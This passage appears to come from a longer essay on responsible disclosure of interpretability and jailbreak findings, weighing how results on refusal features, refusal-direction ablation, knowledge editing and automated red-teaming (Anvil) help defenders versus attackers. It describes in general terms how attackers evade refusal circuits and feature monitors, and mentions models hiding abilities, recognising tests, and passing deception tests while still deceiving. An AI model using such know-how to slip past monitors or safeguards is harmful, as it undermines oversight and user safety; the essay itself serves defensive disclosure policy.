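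| Find out whether a model can do better than its test score | Train it on a few correct answers | The score rises, and it matters whether the model was hiding the ability |
| Find out whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test | Make the test more realistic | The model still seems to recognise the test |
| Check answers for a known problem | Have a language model read a sample | Every answer needs checking, and reading them all costs too much |

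## Deciding what to publish when a finding also helps attackers

An investigator who has found a weakness has to decide whom to tell. An explanation of what makes a safeguard work also implies what would make it fail, so the same report can help both those who defend a model and those who attack it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses dangerous requests when its features for harmful requests become active. A developer who knows this could try to make these features respond to more kinds of disguised requests, but an attacker could look for disguises that leave them inactive.

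### Who can act on a finding

When a model's weights are closed, mainly its developer can inspect its internals, so publishing a finding about them helps the developer more than an attacker. If a paper reports that refusal depends on a particular feature, the developer can measure that feature, retrain the model and replace it for every customer at once. An outsider can't measure or weaken the feature and still has to try prompts, with only a hint about which might work.

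If a model's weights are open, anyone can study its internals, and the effect of publishing a weakness depends largely on what the attacker wants. Some attackers want their own copy of the model to answer harmful requests. No published defence stops them, because they won't install it. Others want to trick a copy that someone else runs, such as a shop's customer-service assistant. The shop can install a repair, so publication helps the shop as well as the attacker, provided the shop hears about the repair and installs it.

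A finding from an open model may also carry over to a closed one. Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens in OpenAI's closed models by studying open models that used the same tokenisers. In the other direction, OpenAI found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, and Vetter and colleagues later found similar features in four open models. Similar features don't guarantee the same weakness, so someone has to test the closed model, and its developer is best placed to do that.

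The risk is real, since researchers have already used what they learned inside open models to construct inputs that get past refusal training.

### The argument for a defender's advantage

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn (2022) argues that most interpretability research improves AI safety more than AI capabilities. The idea comes from biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous in order to develop a vaccine creates a definite danger but may not produce a defence. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses avoids this problem because it doesn't require creating a new virus.

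Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like the second kind of research, for six reasons:

1. A tool that reveals a dangerous model helps immediately, because the developer can turn the model off. Using the same tool to build a better model takes further work.
2. Researchers don't need to create new capabilities to develop the tools.
3. They can use the tools during training, before they release a model.
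4. Methods developed for one kind of network often work on others. Circuits, for instance, came from research on image models.
5. If the tools become fast and automatic, developers could react to dangerous circuits as they form. Hobbhahn is unsure whether this will happen soon.
6. Safety probably requires a detailed understanding of the model, whereas people can improve capabilities by trial and error.

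Hobbhahn expects the advantage mainly from general methods, and thinks that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may bring almost none. Hobbhahn suggests sharing riskier results only with a selected group.

Hobbhahn compares safety with capabilities, and some of the reasons apply differently when comparing defenders with people who try to get past a safeguard. The first reason is partly reversed, because an attacker who learns of a weakness in a model can exploit it the same day, while the developer has to design a fix, check it for side effects and install it.

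Knowing why an attack works helps the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs only one input that works and doesn't have to know why it works, but a developer who doesn't know the cause can block only the inputs that someone has already found. For example, a filter for long repetitions would have missed the other sequences that Yona and colleagues found by studying why repeated words make a model fail.

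A working exploit against a model in use is therefore close to the worst thing to publish, and a general method for repairing models is close to the best. Latent adversarial training may be the nearest equivalent to the broad vaccine, since it can protect against failures even when nobody has found an input that triggers them.

### What an attacker could gain

Barez and colleagues list several ways attackers could exploit interpretability research, and they classify the risk as current. Someone who knows which circuit produces refusals could write requests that don't activate it. If a developer monitors a model using publicly known features, an attacker could look for inputs that avoid those features. *Knowledge editing*, which changes a model's weights to alter a particular fact, lets a developer correct an error, but it also lets someone insert a false fact and pass the model on. An edit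 is harder to notice when it changes less of the rest of the model.

Most of these attacks are much easier with white-box access. Without a model's weights, an attacker can't edit the model or check whether an input avoids activating a given feature. Open models are therefore the most exposed, along with closed models that resemble them.

Agarwal and colleagues warn of "dual-use risks", but they audited eight open models by steering, so anyone who could use their results could already alter the models. Attackers can learn from the audit which models are most vulnerable to steering, as can companies choosing a model to build on.

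Publication can also cause harm when nobody intends an attack. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, worry that organisations will train their models against a published test for deception. A model could then learn to pass the test while remaining deceptive in ways the test doesn't cover, so Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests in reserve. They also expect future models to read about how researchers measure safety. Barez and colleagues add that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that known tools can't read. These risks are reasons to hold back some details of a detector, even one with no known weakness.

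### How much a new result adds

We have to judge the risk of publishing a finding against what attackers could do without it. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, and ordinary fine-tuning can undo safety training without any knowledge of the model's internals. People were doing this to open models before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction.

Many people don't even need to do the fine-tuning themselves. Skye and Eam (2026) needed a model with its refusals removed for a safety experiment, and they used a version of Gemma 4 12B that someone had already put online. They gave an AI agent 12 hours and one graphics processor to fine-tune the model back towards safe behaviour (*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*).

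Suppose 1,000 people want an open model that doesn't refuse, and 950 of them would download or make one even without a new method for removing refusals. Publishing the method could then give such a model to at most 50 more people. It could still help the other 950 if it produces a more capable model than the older methods did.

The refusal direction probably did add something in both respects. People call versions like the one Skye and Eam used "abliterated", a word that comes from ablating this direction. Removing it takes little computation and leaves a model's other abilities mostly intact, whereas careless fine-tuning can damage them. But the same research also warned developers of open models not to rely on refusal training alone. Now that the technique is widely known, another paper on removing refusals from open models would probably add much less than the first.

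The further a closed model is ahead of open models, the more an attacker gains by jailbreaking it. On general benchmarks, the best open models seem to be roughly three months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, jailbreaking the best closed model gives an attacker roughly what an open model would offer three months later. The gap could be larger for the abilities that make a model dangerous.

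### Finding weaknesses without internals

Keeping an internal finding secret protects a model only if attackers can't easily find the same weakness from outside. Anthropic recently measured how fast an outside search can be. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting them. The bounty had hundreds of participants. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

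Anthropic compared jailbreaks found by the automated system with those people had submitted to the bounties. The targets were *classifiers*, separate models that check requests and answers, in this case for help with biological weapons. For each of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, Anthropic compared the system's best jailbreak with the best human submission. Anthropic (2026) reports that the system's jailbreak was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

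Anthropic gave more details in November, when it named the system Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes many separate Claude sessions that attack a model in parallel and adjust to its replies. Anvil can apparently also see the classifiers' scores, which ordinary customers don't get. Seeing those scores is far less access than seeing activations, and nothing in the description involves activations.

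In another test, human experts and Anvil tried to make protected models reveal their normally hidden reasoning. The experts sent about 102,200 requests before they found a substantial leak. Anvil found one after 435.

UK AISI has also developed an automated attack that succeeded against strong defences from Anthropic and OpenAI, using only feedback on whether the defences blocked each input.

These results show that attackers can find serious weaknesses without access to a model's internals. Access might still help the search, but nobody compared Anvil with a version that could read activations. Such a comparison could test whether that version needs fewer requests and whether it finds different weaknesses.

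However, few attackers have anything like Anvil. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, they stopped 97 percent of the sessions, 85 percent of them at the first request. An ordinary customer would therefore struggle to build the same thing with Claude. An attacker could instead use an open model with its refusals removed, but that model would be less capable.

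The developer's main advantage over attackers is time. Before release, it can use its strongest model to search for weaknesses, fix what it finds, and search again. This advantage comes from better access, not from interpretability.

The bounty participants still added to what Anvil found. Anthropic sampled attacks from the participants and from Anvil, and Claude sorted them into 54 strategies. Both groups used 30 of these, only Anvil used six, and only the participants used 18. A developer that relied on Anvil alone might therefore miss a third of the strategies. Those that only the participants used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Some strategies may also seem exclusive to one group because the samples were incomplete.

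### Whether to do the research at all

In opinions that Hobbhahn and Chan collected, Casper suggests that it may often be good to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Nanda agrees that most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing, but opposes secrecy as a general policy because the field needs to get much better at interpretability.

This advice makes sense for research that might create a new capability, which is what they were discussing. It works less well for existing weaknesses. Developers who don't look for a weakness leave it in place, and the comparison with Anvil suggests that an attacker may find it quickly.

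Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing most work. Publication lets more people build on a result, helps newcomers enter the field, makes researchers more careful and brings them criticism. For risky work, they propose widening the audience in steps, starting with a private draft for a few trusted people, then a forum where many readers care about safety, then a public preprint and finally a conference.

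One way to judge a finding's risk is by how much it might help someone build more capable models. By that standard, a fundamental insight into neural networks is risky, and the discovery of another circuit carries very little risk. For attacks on safeguards, the order is nearly the opposite. A theory of how models fit many concepts into few dimensions hardly helps a jailbreaker, but finding one more circuit could help a great deal if that circuit produces the refusals in a widely used model.

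In either case, they warn that nobody can reliably take back something already online, and that a few findings probably account for most of the harm and most of the benefit. A researcher who has published five results without trouble therefore shouldn't assume that the sixth is safe.

### Telling the developer first

Reporting a weakness in a closed model to its developer first is usually best, because only the developer can fix it. Outsiders can report jailbreaks to Anthropic through its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program.

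A good report can help a developer fix more than the reported exploit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company worked with two government testing bodies on its defences. One discovery led it to restructure a safeguard to address the whole class of weaknesses, rather than just block the one exploit. Explaining the mechanism should be especially useful here, because it can show what the weaknesses have in common.

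The drawback is that outsiders can't check what happened. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticizes the lack of public information about which reports a company accepted and why. It describes one bounty on biological risks that accepted only approved applicants, required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and lasted about three months. A finder who signs such an agreement may never be able to publish. If the company decides that the finding is unimportant, other researchers can't challenge that decision.

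Telling the developer about a weakness achieves less when the model is open. The developer can repair the next version, as Google's Gemma team did when Land and Bartolo reported a fault in its tokeniser, but people who have already downloaded the old version can keep using it. If a weakness affects models from several companies, each of them needs to know before the details become public. Someone has to decide whom to tell and make sure that one company's announcement doesn't expose the others.

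### Waiting before publication

Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly use *coordinated disclosure*. They tell the company about the flaw, agree with it on a publication date, and publish then. This gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so before the deadline.

A longer delay is not always safer, because someone else may find the weakness in the meantime. Suppose the chance of this is 1 percent each day. Over two weeks, the chance that an attacker finds it is

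1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.13

and over 90 days it is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The real rate is unknown and surely differs between weaknesses, but automated searches such as Anvil's will tend to raise it. Basing the delay on how long the fix takes is therefore better than using a set period. For an open model that nobody can withdraw, waiting helps only if its users can prepare a defence in that time.

Waiting to publish also delays scrutiny. If the explanation is wrong, the developer may spend the waiting period repairing the wrong part of the model, and nobody outside can point out the mistake.

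### Publishing the mechanism without the exploit

Someone who finds a weakness can describe what goes wrong inside the model and leave out the inputs that cause it. This works best for closed models, because a reader can't easily get from the mechanism to a working input. With open weights, a skilled reader or an AI agent can search for one directly, so leaving out the inputs only delays attackers a little.

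Withholding details mainly hinders replication, which interpretability badly needs. Sandoval, for example, could test Transluce's Bible-verse explanation because the model and the question were public. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. That study would have been much harder to do if the first two papers had left out key details.

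One compromise is to share the full finding with a few independent groups and publish only the parts that don't help attackers. The separate investigations of Mythos 5 by AISI and Anthropic show the benefit of a second group, since readers learned more from the two accounts than they would have from either alone. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the groups, and a student with a good objection probably won't be in one.

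### Releasing a defence with the finding

The finder can also wait until a defence exists and publish the two together. Yona and colleagues did this with the repeated-word failure. Their repair came from the same explanation as the weakness, so it would have been difficult to describe the repair without revealing the weakness.

Publishing a finding together with a defence allows the most scrutiny, because other researchers can test both the explanation and the defence. But it may delay publication for a long time, since finding the cause of a weakness doesn't guarantee finding a fix. A published defence may also create false confidence. Barez and colleagues recommend combining several independent safeguards and testing them against attackers who know exactly how they work. If a safeguard fails as soon as people understand it, a determined attacker would probably have beaten it eventually.

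An imperfect defence can also be worth releasing. In Anthropic's tests of hacking tasks, safeguards made attacks up to 28 times more expensive for Anvil, although most still succeeded. Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. The number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract Fable 5.1's reasoning fell from 33.8 percent to zero, although Anthropic notes that other improvements made in the same period contributed.

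Figures like these let a developer show that a defence has improved without publishing any attacks. But an outsider who doubts that a leak was "substantial" would need to see both the leak and the input that caused it. The developer could show them to an independent tester under an agreement that restricts sharing of the attack but lets the tester publish a verdict.

Barez and colleagues warn against using the risk from attackers to argue against open interpretability research, because openness also lets outsiders find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. That seems right for methods and general explanations. They also advise working with developers to fix a deployed model's failures before publishing a detailed analysis of them, which is compatible with open research. The hardest case is a dangerous weakness in an open model for which no defence exists. Delaying publication doesn't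 remove the weakness from copies already in circulation, and publishing may lead more people to exploit it before anyone has a repair. A finder could start by privately telling the model's developer and the largest companies that run it, since they can at least restrict what their own copies do.
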